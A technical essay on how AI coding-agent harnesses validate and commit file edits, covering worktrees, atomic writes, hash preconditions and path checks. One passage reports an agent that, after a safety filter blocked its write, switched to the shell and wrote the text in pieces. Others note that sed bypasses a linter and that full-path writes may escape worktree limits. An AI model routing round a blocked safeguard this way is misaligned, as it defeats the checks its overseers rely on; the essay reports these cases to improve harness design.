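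Some language servers run project code. According to Nous Research, rust-analyzer, the usual server for Rust, runs a compiler check on every save. That check executes the project's build scripts, which prepare the build, and its procedural macros, which generate code during compilation. If an agent writes a faulty build script, the server can run it as soon as the file is saved, before any test has rejected it. Hermes starts rust-analyzer only in trusted projects, but these automatically include the git project where the user launched Hermes. The agent usually works in that project, so the restriction does little to protect against the agent's own mistakes.

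File watchers can spread an error into the checks meant to catch it. Anthropic's hooks guide describes how to use a hook to reload environment variables, the named settings that programs inherit from the shell, whenever a file such as `.env` changes. Claude Code then applies them before each shell command. Suppose the agent writes the live database's address into `.env` by mistake. The hook loads the new address, and the agent's next command, quite possibly the test suite, runs against the live database and could damage it.

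The guide also shows how to run Prettier, a formatter that standardises code layout, after every edit. Claude Code runs all the hooks for an event in parallel, so if a user sets a formatter and a linter to run after the same edit, the linter may read the file before, during or after the formatter's rewrite. The final file may therefore contain text that the linter didn't check. A formatter's changes are usually harmless, but acceptance safety depends on the harness reporting success for the text it checked.

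Many editors reload an open file when it changes on disk if the user has no unsaved changes. The user may then see a rejected candidate and start to correct the same fault that the agent is about to correct. Claude Code allows an edit to a file that has changed since the model last read it if the passage to be replaced still matches exactly. The model receives a notice that the file contains other changes, but it still has to work out what the user intended.

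Other agents may cause the most trouble when they read an unchecked candidate, because they can build on it. Claude Code runs its subagents in the background by default, so several can work at once. Suppose one agent writes a function that returns a price in cents when the task called for dollars. A second agent reads the function and writes an invoice page that divides the result by 100. The first agent's tests then fail and it corrects the function, but the invoice page now shows a hundredth of the right price. Restoring or repairing the first file does not correct the second, and the first agent's tests may not cover the invoice page.

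Quickly repairing the file helps some of these readers but not others. A second agent that opens the file only occasionally is much less likely to read the rejected version. But a watcher may respond to every write, so a rejected version that lasts even a second can trigger a reload or a build. One remedy is for a program to check the file before using it. Claude Code, for instance, lets a hook block a change to Claude Code's settings files from taking effect after another program has written it. But this protects only the program that runs the check, so every other reader would need its own.

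## How can a change be checked before it reaches the target file?

A harness can check a change before it reaches the target file by building it somewhere else, running the checks there and writing it to the target only if it passes. Running tests this way usually requires a copy of the whole project that is similar enough for the results to apply to the original. A harness designed to check first may not do so in practice. AtomCode, an open-source agent, still has a step for rejecting bad edits while they are still in memory, but that step no longer contains any checks.

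### The checking-first loop

The loop below works for one file or for a set of files.

```
repeat up to N times:
    base      = hashes of the target files and the files the checks rely on
    candidate = the whole change, built in a separate place from those files
    report    = result of running the checks on candidate

    if report contains a failure:
        discard candidate, give report to the model, try again
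    if the current hashes differ from base:
        discard candidate, try again       # someone else changed a file

    commit exactly the candidate that passed
    return success

return failure                             # the agent wrote nothing to the target files
```

The hashes identify the version of the project that the candidate started from. The harness should compute them from the same bytes it copies. Otherwise a user could save a file between the copying and the hashing, and the harness would not detect the change. The hashes also need to cover files that the tests use but the agent doesn't edit. If the agent edits `invoice.py` and the tests also import `tax.py`, a change to `tax.py` during the test run makes the result out of date.

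A discarded candidate never reaches the target file, but the harness can still keep its text in the separate place so that the model can repair it instead of starting again. PYTHALAB-MERA also makes this repair possible, by leaving rejected candidates in the target file.

Another program could still save a file between the last comparison and the commit. Atomic replacement and hash preconditions, which make a write conditional on the file's current content, address that risk.

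A candidate can wait in four main places.

| Place | What can check it there | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Parsers, linters, many type checkers | Little, unless the harness needs a second set of language tools | Nothing can run the program |
| Temporary file | The same, plus tools that accept only a file path | One extra file | The file may lose its links to the rest of the project |
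| Second working copy | Builds, tests and servers | Disk space, and setting up packages, ports and databases | The copy can differ from the original |
| Remote machine | Builds, tests and human review | Minutes of waiting, and a machine to run on | Local settings and unsaved work are missing |

### Memory and temporary files

A check that needs only a file's text can run before the harness writes anything. A Rust library documented on docs.rs has a function that parses proposed text "without touching disk". If the library has no parser for the language, the function returns no verdict. The harness must then either refuse the edit, which blocks all work in that language, or accept it unchecked.

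AtomCode once did more of this kind of checking. Version 4.23.1 still passes each edit through an in-memory validation function, whose result includes a field for rejecting the edit, but the developers have removed every check from the function, so it accepts everything. The old checks looked for duplicated blocks, unbalanced braces and unbalanced HTML tags. A comment in the source records "7 false rejections today, 0 true catches" for the structural checks. The duplicate check had rejected ordinary HTML, which repeats the same tags many times.

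AtomCode now checks syntax after the write and returns a warning if it finds an error. For JavaScript and Python, it runs external programs on the saved file. These programs need a file on disk, but it could be a temporary one. For JSON, it reads back text that the harness already had in memory, so it could have run the check before the write. That would have kept the broken `settings.json` in the earlier example from reaching the server.

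Seven false rejections in a day are a good reason to drop crude rules such as counting braces, but much weaker evidence against a real parser, which seldom rejects valid code. The developers also argue that a compiler finds the same errors after the edit and describes them better. That is a sound argument about helping the model, but a check after the edit doesn't protect a program that reads the file before the compiler has finished.

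Type checks usually need the rest of the project too. In 2024, developers of the code editor Cursor tried to run these checks without saving the agent's edits. Lunnemark's *Iterating with shadow workspaces* describes the simplest approach, which was to give the language server a second copy of the file in memory. But the user's editing relied on the same server, so the copy would appear in the user's search results. In Go, the server would report functions as declared twice, and in Rust it would report no errors, because no other file imported the copy.

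Cursor opened a hidden second window on the same folder, applied the agent's edit there without saving it, and returned any errors to the agent. Several agents could share the window if Cursor reset it to each agent's version in turn. The window roughly doubled memory use, so Cursor made the feature optional and closed the window after 15 minutes without activity. The design could not run programs in any language, and it could not check Rust code because rust-analyzer runs the compiler on files saved to disk.

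Cursor has since dropped the feature. According to a reply in the Cursor forum thread *Is cursor shadow workspace still available?*, Cursor's agent now edits files first and checks for errors afterwards, while isolated background work runs in git worktrees or on cloud machines.

A temporary file lets the harness use tools that accept only a path, but the file's location can affect the results. A Python file that imports a neighbouring module can fail in the system's temporary directory even though the code is right. The import works if the temporary file is next to the original, but a file watcher or test runner may pick up the extra file, and a language server may report the same duplicate declarations that Cursor wanted to avoid. Temporary files are therefore best for checks that need only one file at a time.

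### A second working copy

The usual way to copy a project for testing is to create a git worktree, a second directory with its own branch and files that shares the original's history. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents update tests, gives each task its own worktree and describes this as much lighter than using a separate Docker container (an isolated environment with its own files and software) for each project.

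A new worktree contains only what git has recorded, so it lacks the user's uncommitted edits. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes an assistant that copies those edits into the worktree and saves them as a baseline commit, so the agent starts from the same state as the user. At the end, the assistant replays only the changes made after the baseline, so the user's unfinished edits are not included in the agent's work.

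A new worktree also lacks files that git ignores, such as local settings and installed packages. Claude Code lets the user list what to carry over in a file called `.worktreeinclude`. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that worktrees are only partly separate. All worktrees of a repository share its `.git` directory. If the user permanently approves a shell command in one worktree, the approval usually applies in all of them. Git also keeps its hooks, which are scripts it runs at events such as a commit, in the shared directory by default. An agent that changed a hook from its worktree could affect the user's next commit.

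Some filesystems can make a copy-on-write clone, which shares its data with the original until one of them changes. *Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) uses these clones to give each agent a private copy of the project, where it can edit and test without approval prompts. When the agent asks to commit, the system compares the whole batch of changes with both the starting version and the current real files, and can run a verification command before changing any real files. The user then approves the commit, unless they have already approved such commits for a limited time.

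Zhao's system cloned 1,000 files in 6.3 milliseconds on a Mac and in 16 to 35 milliseconds on three Linux filesystems. Lunnemark reports that cloning Cursor's own repository with a standard Mac command took 45 seconds. Zhao found that command about 16 times slower than the method Zhao's system uses, or roughly 100 milliseconds per 1,000 files. At that rate, 45 seconds would correspond to around 450,000 files, which Zhao's method would clone in about three seconds. This is only a rough comparison, because the machines and projects differed.

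Much of the remaining difference comes from what each copy includes. Zhao's system skips `.git`, the Rust build directory `target` and the JavaScript package directory `node_modules`. Lunnemark lists the last two among the folders a copy needs to run a project. Zhao's system gives Rust builds a separate cache, but a JavaScript project still has to get its packages from somewhere before its tests can run. The time from an empty directory to a working test suite would be a fairer measure than cloning time alone.

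### A remote machine and a merge gate

The agent can also work on another machine and return its result as a branch or a pull request, which is a request to merge a branch into the project's main version. The hosting service can enforce a merge gate, a rule that blocks the merge until the required tests pass or a reviewer approves. If the target files are those on the main branch, all the changes from a task are checked together before they reach those files.

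A remote machine keeps the agent's mistakes away from the user's files and processes, though they can still affect online services that both machines can reach. But the remote machine has only what the user has uploaded, so it may lack local edits, passwords and test data. For a one-line change, a wait of several minutes may be worse than the mistake it prevents.

An agent can return its work as a separate patch that nothing has checked. In SWE-agent, the submit command collects the model's changes into a patch and ends the session without running a test. SWE-agent can then open a pull request, where a merge gate can still stop a bad change. It can also apply the patch directly to the user's local repository, in which case the user's files may receive code that has passed no tests.

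Two pull requests can also pass their checks separately but break the code once both are merged. Suppose one renames a function and the other adds a new call to the old name. Each branch works alone, and git can merge both without a conflict because they touch different lines. Testing each branch separately misses the problem. A merge queue catches it by testing each change together with the ones ahead of it before it reaches the main version.

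### SWE-agent and Aider

A July 2024 log prints the code of SWE-agent's edit command, which writes, checks and undoes in these steps:

1. Run the linter flake8 on the current file and keep the list of existing errors.
2. Copy the file to a backup.
3. Write the edited text "directly back into the original file".
4. If the file is a Python file, run flake8 again and look for new errors.
5. If there are any, show them to the model and restore the backup.

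Because the command compares the errors before and after an edit, the model can still edit a file that already had errors. But files in other languages pass automatically, so the command would accept a `settings.json` with a missing comma. If the process died between the third step and the fifth, the rejected text would stay in the original file. SWE-agent normally works on a copy of the repository inside a container, so this would damage the copy and not the user's own files.

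The original *SWE-agent* paper provides the only direct measurement of this check. It tested GPT-4 Turbo on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports with tests, and removed parts of the editing interface.

| Editing interface | Tasks solved | Share of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Edit command that rejects new errors | 54 | 18.0% |
| Edit command without the linter | 45 | 15.0% |
| No edit command, only the shell | 31 | 10.3% |

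The agent completed nine more tasks with the check. If we treat the two runs as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is about three percentage points, as large as the difference itself, so chance could explain it. The comparison also combines two effects of the linter, which shows the model an error message and discards the faulty edit. A check that only reported errors might have helped just as much.

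The linter rejected at least one edit in 51.7% of runs on the full benchmark. A model starting an edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually getting it accepted, but after one rejection the chance fell to 57.2%. Difficult edits are more likely both to fail once and to fail again, so the drop doesn't show that rejection made the model worse.

No newer study seems to have repeated this comparison with a current model. Fan and colleagues kept their post-edit checks the same in every condition, so their results do not isolate the effect. In a related experiment, *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026) gave models access to a compiler. Syntax errors fell by 75.5% and undefined references by 86.8%, which the paper attributes to the compiler's clear messages identifying the faulty line. This supports giving the model feedback, but the compiler did not block any edits. The best reason to block a faulty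 edit is still to protect whatever else reads the file, which none of these experiments measured.

Aider writes edits to the files before linting or testing them, and it doesn't undo them afterwards. According to OpenOxide's *Streaming Edits*, a third-party reading that quotes Aider's source, Aider waits for the model's full reply and does a dry run to see whether each passage to be replaced matches the file. Next it writes the files, makes a git commit, and then runs the linter and any tests. Another reading of the code, by 0bserver07, gives the same order. The dry run therefore checks where each edit goes before Aider writes it, but not whether the new code works.

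If the linter finds an error, Aider asks the user whether the model should try to fix it. The code that OpenOxide's *LSP Diagnostics* quotes does not revert the edit if the user declines. By then the faulty version is in both the target file and the git history, though the git commit makes the change easy to undo.

### One gate for the whole change

Suppose `prices.py` defines a function `get_total`, and `invoice.py` and `basket.py` both import it. The agent has to rename it to `total_with_tax`. As in the earlier rename, the first edit breaks the project whichever file the agent starts with, so a gate that checked the whole project after each edit would reject that edit.

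Checking one file at a time can instead miss errors that span files. SWE-agent's linter would accept each edit, because it checks for undefined names within a file but doesn't open `prices.py` to see whether an imported name exists. It would also accept the result if the agent never edited `basket.py`. Within a single file, the linter can be too strict, as it was for the agent that tried to remove a function's argument.

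Checking the whole change at once avoids both problems. The agent makes the three edits in a separate copy of the project, in any order, and the harness runs the full checks afterward. If `basket.py` still imports the old name, the import fails and none of the three files reaches the real project. The agent can still run a linter or some of the tests between edits, but then the model sees any failure without the edit being blocked.

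The agent also has to see its own unfinished edits, or it may rename the same function twice. *StagedWorkspace* (2026) describes one way to do this for agents that work on collections of documents. The system keeps the accepted files and an ordered journal of proposed operations, and shows the agent the files as they would look with those operations applied. Before the next search, the system either updates its parsed text of the changed files or marks that text as stale. It applies the operations to the accepted files only if verification passes and the edit is accepted.

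Larger changes are held longer, which gives other people more time to edit the same files. If someone else edits one of those files once an hour on average, at random times, the chance of a conflict is about 2% for a change held for one minute and 39% for one held for half an hour. It therefore makes sense to commit after the smallest set of edits that leaves the project working. In the example, that set includes the edits to all three files, but not the rest of the afternoon's work.

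### Five conditions for write-time safety

Putting the checks before the write delivers write-time safety only under five conditions.

The harness must write exactly the bytes it checked. Suppose it checks a shell script with Unix line endings in memory, and its file-writing function then converts them to Windows ones. The script passed the check, but the version on disk may fail to start on Linux. A formatter that runs after the tests causes the same mismatch, but usually does less harm.

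Zhao's system has an unusual version of this fault because it saves time by skipping files whose size and modification time have not changed. If an agent rewrote a file at the same length and restored its old timestamp, the system would leave that edit out of the commit. Zhao calls this failure safe because nothing unreviewed reaches the real project. But the agent's tests ran with that edit in place, so the files that do get committed may not work without it.

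The target must not have changed while the candidate was being checked. If the tests take two minutes and the user meanwhile fixes a typo in `invoice.py`, writing the agent's version would erase the correction. *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of shared work, which most earlier benchmarks left out. If the target has changed, the loop above discards the candidate, which is simple but wastes the agent's work.

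Zhao's system merges the two versions instead, which produces a new text that the agent has not tested. If the user added a call to a function that the agent renamed, the merge can still succeed because the edits are on different lines. Running a verification command on the merged files can catch the broken call. In Zhao's tests, the system caught all ten conflicts of this kind, but verification is optional, and what it catches depends on the command the user chooses.

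The test environment must match the real one. Suppose a project uses a PostgreSQL database, but its address is in an ignored `.env` file that the worktree lacks, so the application falls back to SQLite. By default, SQLite accepts text in a column meant for numbers, so the tests pass, but the accepted code fails on PostgreSQL. Copying `.env` into the worktree would fix the mismatch, but if the file contains the live database's address, the tests would run against live data. The worktree needs a separate PostgreSQL database with different contents.

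Checks must not alter the target. If a project's settings contain the full path `/home/ana/shop/data` and a test empties the data directory before it starts, running that test in a second copy of the project would still empty the original directory. Links can cause the same problem. In the September deletion, the supposed copy contained links to the live project. Lunnemark rejected hard links, which give one file several names, because a program in the copy could change the original. A sandbox that allows writes only inside the copy can stop the test from emptying the original directory, but hard links need more care because the shared file is also inside the copy.

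Some checks also edit files by design. OpenOxide's example of a custom lint command for Aider is `ruff check --fix`, which corrects some of the errors it finds. If this command runs on the target file, it writes those corrections before they have been checked. Running it on a separate copy is harmless if the harness treats the corrected text as a new candidate and repeats the earlier checks.

The check must also cover every way the agent can write to the file. The linter in SWE-agent's edit command rejects an undefined name in a Python file, but the model can avoid the linter by writing the same line with the shell utility `sed`. Varun (2026) makes the same point in *Before the First Edit?* about rules that check only editor requests. Zhao's guarantees likewise depend on the user having disabled the agent's ordinary file and shell tools or redirected them through the system.

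Claude Code blocks several of these routes. While a session is in a worktree, it stops the edit tools from changing the main copy and blocks shell commands that run, or might run, in the main copy. But the restrictions listed in the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* do not clearly cover a command that runs in the worktree and writes to the main copy by its full path, so a sandbox would be a more reliable barrier.

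A harness can also skip a gate when the gate's requirements are not met. If the project isn't a git repository or has no commits yet, *KISS Sorcar* works directly in the user's files instead of a worktree. This lets the task continue, but without git history the user has no earlier version to restore. To guarantee write-time safety, a harness would have to stop at that point or make an ordinary copy of the folder.

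## What stops a write from being left half done or overwriting newer work?

A crash while the harness is saving a candidate that passed its checks can leave the target file half written, and even a successful save can erase a correction the user made a minute earlier. Replacing the file in one step prevents half-written files, and comparing hashes before the write prevents most lost corrections. Neither is enough for a change to several files, because a harness normally replaces them one at a time.

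### How an ordinary save can destroy a file

Programs commonly save a file by opening it, truncating it (cutting its length to zero) and writing the new text. The old text is gone as soon as the file is truncated. If the harness then crashes or is killed before it finishes writing, the file is left empty or with only the beginning of the new text. A full disk can have the same effect even if the harness keeps running, because the truncation succeeds and the write then fails.

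A power cut can destroy text even after the write appears to have finished, because operating systems keep newly written data in memory and move it to the disk later, often after several seconds. A harness can therefore report success for a file that is empty when the machine restarts.

Even without a crash, another program can read the file during the gap. In the earlier example, a development server that opened `settings.json` just after the truncation would read an empty file, even if the new settings were correct.

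A cut-off JSON file fails to parse, so somebody will probably notice. But a file with one setting per line can lose its last few lines and still be valid. If one of those lines held the address of the test database, the program might start with a default address instead.

In one published version of its Rust source, Codex's patch tool works out a file's new text, then passes it to a standard library function that truncates the file and writes into it. *File Editing and Patches*, a third-party comparison of four harnesses, lists an atomic write for Hermes Agent's patch tool.

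### Replacing the file in one step

The standard remedy is to prepare the new version as a separate file and then give it the target's name. Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient Write*, describe a tool server that does this for coding agents. The write goes as follows:

1. Create a temporary file on the same filesystem as the target, usually in the same directory. The request should fail if a file of that name already exists.
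2. Write the whole text, then call `fsync`, which waits until the operating system has passed the data to the disk. Without this call, some filesystems can record the later rename before the text, which leaves an empty file after a power cut.
3. Read the temporary file back and compare its SHA-256 hash with the candidate's. If they differ, delete the temporary file and report an error.
4. Rename the temporary file to the target's name, which replaces the old file.

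If the harness crashes before the fourth step, the old file is intact and only a stray temporary file is left behind. The comparison in the third step can catch a short write or a bug in the harness, but it will often miss a disk fault because the operating system usually serves the read from memory.

POSIX, the standard for file operations on Unix-like systems, requires the rename to be atomic for other programs, so any program that opens the target's name gets either the whole old file or the whole new one. But this method lacks several properties that people might expect of an ordinary save.

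| Matter | What happens on a rename | What the harness can do |
|---|---|---|
| Durability | After a power cut, the name may lead to the old file again, because `fsync` on a file need not cover its directory entry. | Call `fsync` on the directory too. |
| Permissions | The target takes on the temporary file's owner and permissions, so a script may stop being executable. | Copy them from the old file first. |
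| Symbolic links | If the target is a link, the rename replaces the link and leaves the file behind it unchanged. | Find the real file first and replace that. |
| Hard links | The file's other names still lead to the old text. | Detect them and refuse, or write in place. |
| Another filesystem | The rename fails. Tools such as `mv` then copy the file instead, which is not atomic. | Create the temporary file next to the target. |

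A rename can also bypass a protection that the user set. On Unix-like systems, replacing a file requires write permission on its directory, not on the file itself. If a user makes `settings.json` read-only, an ordinary save fails, but a rename can replace the file without any error. A harness that uses renames should therefore check that the existing file is writable before replacing it.

The protocol that Agyemang and colleagues describe handles links by resolving each path before writing. Its listed steps don't include copying the permissions or flushing the directory. Without that flush, a power cut can undo a write that the tool has reported as successful, though the file would still be whole.

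### How good is the evidence for Resilient Write?

Resilient Write came out of a session in April 2026, in which an agent was writing a technical report that quoted web request headers. The headers contained the first few characters of an API key, with the rest already redacted. A safety filter in the agent's write tool matched those characters and rejected the text without telling the agent why. The agent sent the same text five more times over about two minutes, then switched to the shell and appended the document to a file in pieces.

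An atomic write would not have helped, because nothing had been half written. Agyemang and colleagues state that the session also involved truncation and an interruption, but their account of it describes only the rejected write and treats an interruption as something that could have happened. The incident is a better argument for clear error messages, which Resilient Write also provides. Each failure returns one of five error types:

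- `blocked`: a content filter or policy rejected the text.
- `stale_precondition`: the file has changed since the agent read it.
- `write_corruption`: the text read back does not match the text sent.
- `quota_exceeded`: the disk is full or a size limit applies.
- `policy_violation`: the path or the permissions do not allow the write.

An agent should reread the file after a stale precondition error, but resending text that a filter has blocked is pointless. The error also includes a suggested action and a limit on identical retries. When the researchers replayed the April session, the agent checked the text with Resilient Write's risk scorer, removed the key's opening characters and saved the report on its first try. This was a single replay of the incident the system was designed around.

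The paper reports much larger benefits in a comparison with two simpler ways of writing.

| Measure | Ordinary write | Temporary file and rename | Resilient Write | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery time | 10 s | 5.5 s | 2 s | Measured during development |
| Wasted tool calls | 25% | 12.5% | 3% | Measured during development |
| Chance of losing data | 5% | 1% | 0.1% | Estimate |
| Agent corrects its own error | 5% | 15% | 65% | Estimate |

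The paper's claims of 50 times less data loss and 13 times more self-correction come from the two estimated rows of its table. To inform those estimates, the researchers had Gemma 3, a language model run locally, rank how badly each type of failure affects an agent's productivity. A severity ranking doesn't show how often files are lost, so neither ratio is evidence that Resilient Write works. The table's heading labels all four measures as estimated, although two were measured, and the paper doesn't state how many trials were used for those two.

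The software has 186 automated tests, 17 of which cover the atomic write and its log. One of these 17 changes a file from outside the tool and confirms that the tool then refuses to write. None of the tests the paper describes kills the process or cuts the power during a write, which is the kind of interruption the temporary file is meant to protect against.

The researchers also ran a benchmark in which models had to use Resilient Write and a companion tool for reading files. Thirteen models attempted six scenarios three times each. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed every trial. In one scenario, the file changed while the model was reading it in pieces, and the next read returned a `stale_precondition` error. Eleven of the thirteen models recovered in all three trials. Llama 4 Scout recovered once, and GPT-5.5 Pro never did, probably because the service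 was limiting its requests.

This is decent evidence that models respond sensibly when a tool reports that a file has changed. It provides little evidence about Resilient Write's effect on data loss, because every model used the same tools and no scenario interrupted a write.

### Lost updates

A write that completes correctly can still destroy work. As in the earlier case of a typo fixed during a test run, the agent's save erases any edit that a person or another agent has made since the agent read the file. Database researchers call this a lost update, and an atomic rename does not prevent it.

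Suppose an agent is rewriting `invoice.py` while the user corrects the tax rate in the same file.

| Time | Event | No protection | Hash precondition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Agent reads the file. | Harness records nothing. | Harness records hash A. |
| 10:00:20 | User corrects the tax rate and saves. | File has the new rate. | File has the new rate and hash B. |
| 10:00:30 | Agent sends its version, based on the old text. | Harness writes it, and the old rate returns. | Harness finds B where it expected A, and refuses. |
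| 10:00:32 | | Agent reports success. | Agent reads the file again and finds the new rate. |
| 10:00:45 | | | Agent sends a version based on B. Harness writes it, and both changes survive. |

The precondition only works if the agent has read the file, so harnesses often also require the agent to read a file before changing it. Fan and colleagues' harness, described earlier, enforces both rules. *Orchestral AI* (Roman and Roman, 2026) describes a framework for building agents that does the same. If the model tries to edit a file it has not read in the current conversation, the edit tool returns an error with instructions to read the file first and copy the exact text it wants to change. If the file has changed since the model read it, the tool returns the times of the last read and the modification, with an instruction to read the file again.

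Reading first also helps prevent an agent from accidentally overwriting an existing file when it means to create a new one. In the version described above, Codex's patch tool added files by writing to the path without checking whether something was already there. Resilient Write has a separate mode for new files that does not write if the target exists. In its overwrite mode, the expected hash is optional, so an agent that leaves it out gets no protection from lost updates.

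The reading rule is weaker in long sessions. The harness has a record that the model read the file, but it may since have removed the file's text from the model's context to make room. The model then satisfies the rule without having the text in context. Comparing hashes doesn't catch this either, because the file hasn't changed.

Some harnesses compare modification times instead of hashes. According to *File Editing and Patches*, Claude Code 2.1.88 refused an edit if the file's modification time had changed since the model read it. This check is faster because the harness does not have to read the whole file, but it is less accurate. Saving the same text again causes a false alarm, and a tool that restores the old timestamp hides a real change. Anthropic's documentation describes the looser rule mentioned earlier, which allows the edit if the passage to be replaced still matches exactly.

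The looser rule is reasonable for edits to a passage. The harness reads the current file, replaces the passage and saves the result, so the user's corrections elsewhere in the file survive. Only an edit made between that read and the save can be lost. The combined text can still be wrong, as with the merges in Zhao's system. The looser rule is not reasonable when a model sends a whole new file, because that file leaves out any changes made since the model read the old one.

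A hash precondition shortens the period in which an edit can be lost, but leaves a small gap between the comparison and the rename. Suppose the user saves the file once every two minutes on average, at random times. If the agent takes 30 seconds to compose its version and the harness doesn't compare hashes, the chance of erasing a save is about 22%. If the harness compares hashes 20 milliseconds before the rename, the chance falls to about 1 in 6,000. In Agyemang and colleagues' protocol, the comparison comes before the temporary file is written, flushed and read back, so the gap includes all of that work. Repeating the comparison just before the rename would shorten the gap.

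A lock would close the gap entirely if every program used it, but text editors and shell commands generally do not. Linux can also swap the names of two files in one step, so a harness could swap in the new version and hash the old one it gets back. If someone had saved a newer edit at the last moment, the hash would differ, but the harness would still have the edit and could restore it.

Hashing a file on disk doesn't detect changes the user has typed in an editor but not saved. The agent may therefore write its version without a conflict, and the user's next save may then erase the agent's work. Many editors warn the user when the file on disk is newer than the version on screen, but this protects the agent's change only if the user reads the warning.

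### Three atomic writes are not one atomic change

The earlier rename of `get_total` to `total_with_tax` needed edits to three files. Suppose the harness has tested the complete change in a separate copy and now replaces the real files one by one, starting with `prices.py`. The table shows the state of the project if the machine loses power at each point.

| Power fails | `prices.py` | `invoice.py` | `basket.py` | Does the project work? |
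|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first rename | Old | Old | Old | Yes |
| After the first | New | Old | Old | No. Two files import a name that is gone. |
| After the second | New | New | Old | No. `basket.py` still imports the old name. |
| After the third | New | New | New | Yes |

After the second rename, every file is whole, and each one matches a version that passed the tests as part of a complete project, but no check covered this mix of old and new files. A change to *n* files, written in a fixed order, passes through *n* − 1 such mixes, so a change to 20 files has 19. Better validation would not remove any of them, because the tests already gave the correct result for the complete change. However thorough the checks are, writing a set of files is safe only if the whole set changes as a unit.

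Agyemang and colleagues acknowledge this limit. If an agent crashes before writing the last of three files, Resilient Write cannot return the project to a consistent state. It logs each write only after the write succeeds, so after a crash the log shows which files changed but not which ones the agent still had to change.

A harness can greatly shorten the dangerous period by preparing all the temporary files before it renames any. Suppose writing, flushing and checking each file takes 20 milliseconds, and renaming it takes 0.1 milliseconds. If the harness handles 20 files one at a time, about 380 milliseconds pass between the first rename and the last, compared with about 2 milliseconds if it prepares all 20 first. If the disk fills up, preparing first also means the harness will usually fail before it has changed any target file.

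To recover from a crash in those 2 milliseconds, the harness needs a record of the planned changes. Before the first rename, it can save a list of the target files with their old and new hashes and the locations of the temporary files. When it next starts, it reads the list and finishes the remaining renames. Databases use the same method, known as write-ahead logging, and Agyemang and colleagues name it as future work. Until the harness restarts, other programs still find a mix of old and new files. The harness also has to compare hashes again before it finishes the renames, because the user may have repaired one of the files by hand.

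Web server operators often avoid mixing old and new files by keeping each version of a site in its own directory and switching one link from the old directory to the new. This suits a finished release better than a project that someone is editing, because open editors and running programs can keep using files in the old directory. A filesystem that holds back the whole set of changes can avoid this problem, but it is more complex.

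### What git and Codex do when one file fails

A patch that does not fit the files is much more common than a power cut. A patch lists changes to one or more files and quotes some of the existing lines so that a program can find where each change belongs. If the third file no longer contains the quoted lines, the program needs a rule for handling the first two.

By default, `git apply` checks every part of a patch against the files before changing any of them, and if any part doesn't match, it applies none of the patch. The `--reject` option makes it apply the parts that do match.

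Codex's patch tool can run in two ways. When Codex recognises a patch in the model's request, it first works out the resulting text of every file, and a mismatch in any file stops the patch before anything is written. The first Rust version of Codex already had this check. The code that writes the changes, however, handles the files one at a time, reading each file's current text, applying the change and saving the result before moving to the next. If the third file fails, it returns an error and leaves the first two changed.

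| Failure | `git apply` | Codex with the pre-check | Codex's writing code alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patch is malformed | Changes nothing | Changes nothing | Changes nothing |
| The third file lacks the quoted lines | Changes nothing | Changes nothing | First two files stay changed |
| The disk fills up at the third file | Earlier files can stay changed | First two files stay changed | First two files stay changed |

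The last column applies when the patch command runs outside Codex's own handling. A patch can also be left half applied after a successful pre-check if someone edits the third file before the tool reaches it. *File Editing and Patches* states that Codex and the other harnesses it compares never leave a patch half applied. For Codex, that is true when the patch is malformed, but not when a failure occurs during writing. OpenAI has since changed how the tool accesses the filesystem, so newer versions may behave differently.

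A half-applied patch also makes it harder for the model to retry. In that version of the source, the tool lists the changed files only if the whole patch succeeds. After a failure, it reports which file caused the error but not which files had already changed. If the model sends the same patch again, the patch now fails at the first file, which no longer contains the old lines. If the patch adds text to that file without quoting any existing lines, the tool adds the text a second time.

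OpenAI also offers the patch format to developers who build their own harnesses. *Apply Patch*, its guide for them, tells them to decide whether one failed patch should undo everything or whether each file should succeed or fail separately. Each call in this version of the tool covers a single file, so the harness has to group the calls itself if all three files of a rename must change together.

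The source of *claudette 0.9.0*, a smaller agent, documents a patch tool that either applies every part of a patch or changes nothing and reports an error for each part. The tests for *vtcode-core 0.98.4*, another smaller agent, include one for restoring a file after a failed update has partly written it. This kind of restore works when the harness keeps running after the error. If the harness crashes, nothing restores the files until it restarts, and then only if it saved the old versions to disk before it began writing.

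## What limits where an agent can write?

An agent can write code that passes every test and still put it somewhere the user never meant the agent to touch. Harnesses guard against this with operating-system sandboxes, rules on their own edit tools, and filters on shell commands. Of these, only a sandbox limits what a running command can write, and its usual setting leaves the whole project writable.

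Suppose Ana develops a shop's website in `/home/ana/shop` and keeps the live version in `/home/ana/shop-live`. She asks an agent to fix the tax calculation in the development version. The agent writes a correct `invoice.py` but puts it in `shop-live`, because it found that path in a deployment script. Ana gave permission only for changes in `shop`. The file still passes every check on its content, and better tests would not reveal the mistake, because the code works equally well in either folder.

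To permit or refuse a write, the harness needs the file's real location, the kind of operation (create, change or delete) and a record of what the user agreed to, none of which is in the candidate's text.

### Checking the path

A harness's edit tool receives the path from the model as text, and the text may lead somewhere unexpected. A careful harness handles it in four steps:

1. Resolve the path to a real location by following every `..` and every link, including links in the folder names. If the file does not exist yet, resolve the folder it will go in.
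2. Compare that location with the allowed root, one folder name at a time. A plain text comparison would accept `/home/ana/shop-live/invoice.py`, because it begins with `/home/ana/shop`.
3. Apply any narrower rules, such as a read-only folder inside a writable project.
4. Write to the same file or folder that passed the check.

The harness should let the operating system resolve paths. If `data` is a symbolic link to `/mnt/disk/archive`, then `data/../notes.txt` means `/mnt/disk/notes.txt`. A harness that deleted `data/..` from the text would check a different file, `notes.txt` in the project.

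Fan and colleagues' harness resolves links this way and rejects any path that leaves the project. The same check would have helped in the September deletion. If the cleanup script had resolved each folder before deleting its contents, it would have found that the 614 junctions led out of the old mirror.

OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a beta feature of Codex in which a rule for a narrower path overrides a rule for a broader one. If two rules name the same path, `deny` beats `write` and `write` beats `read`. A user can therefore make the project writable, keep one folder in it read-only and block all access to `.env` files.

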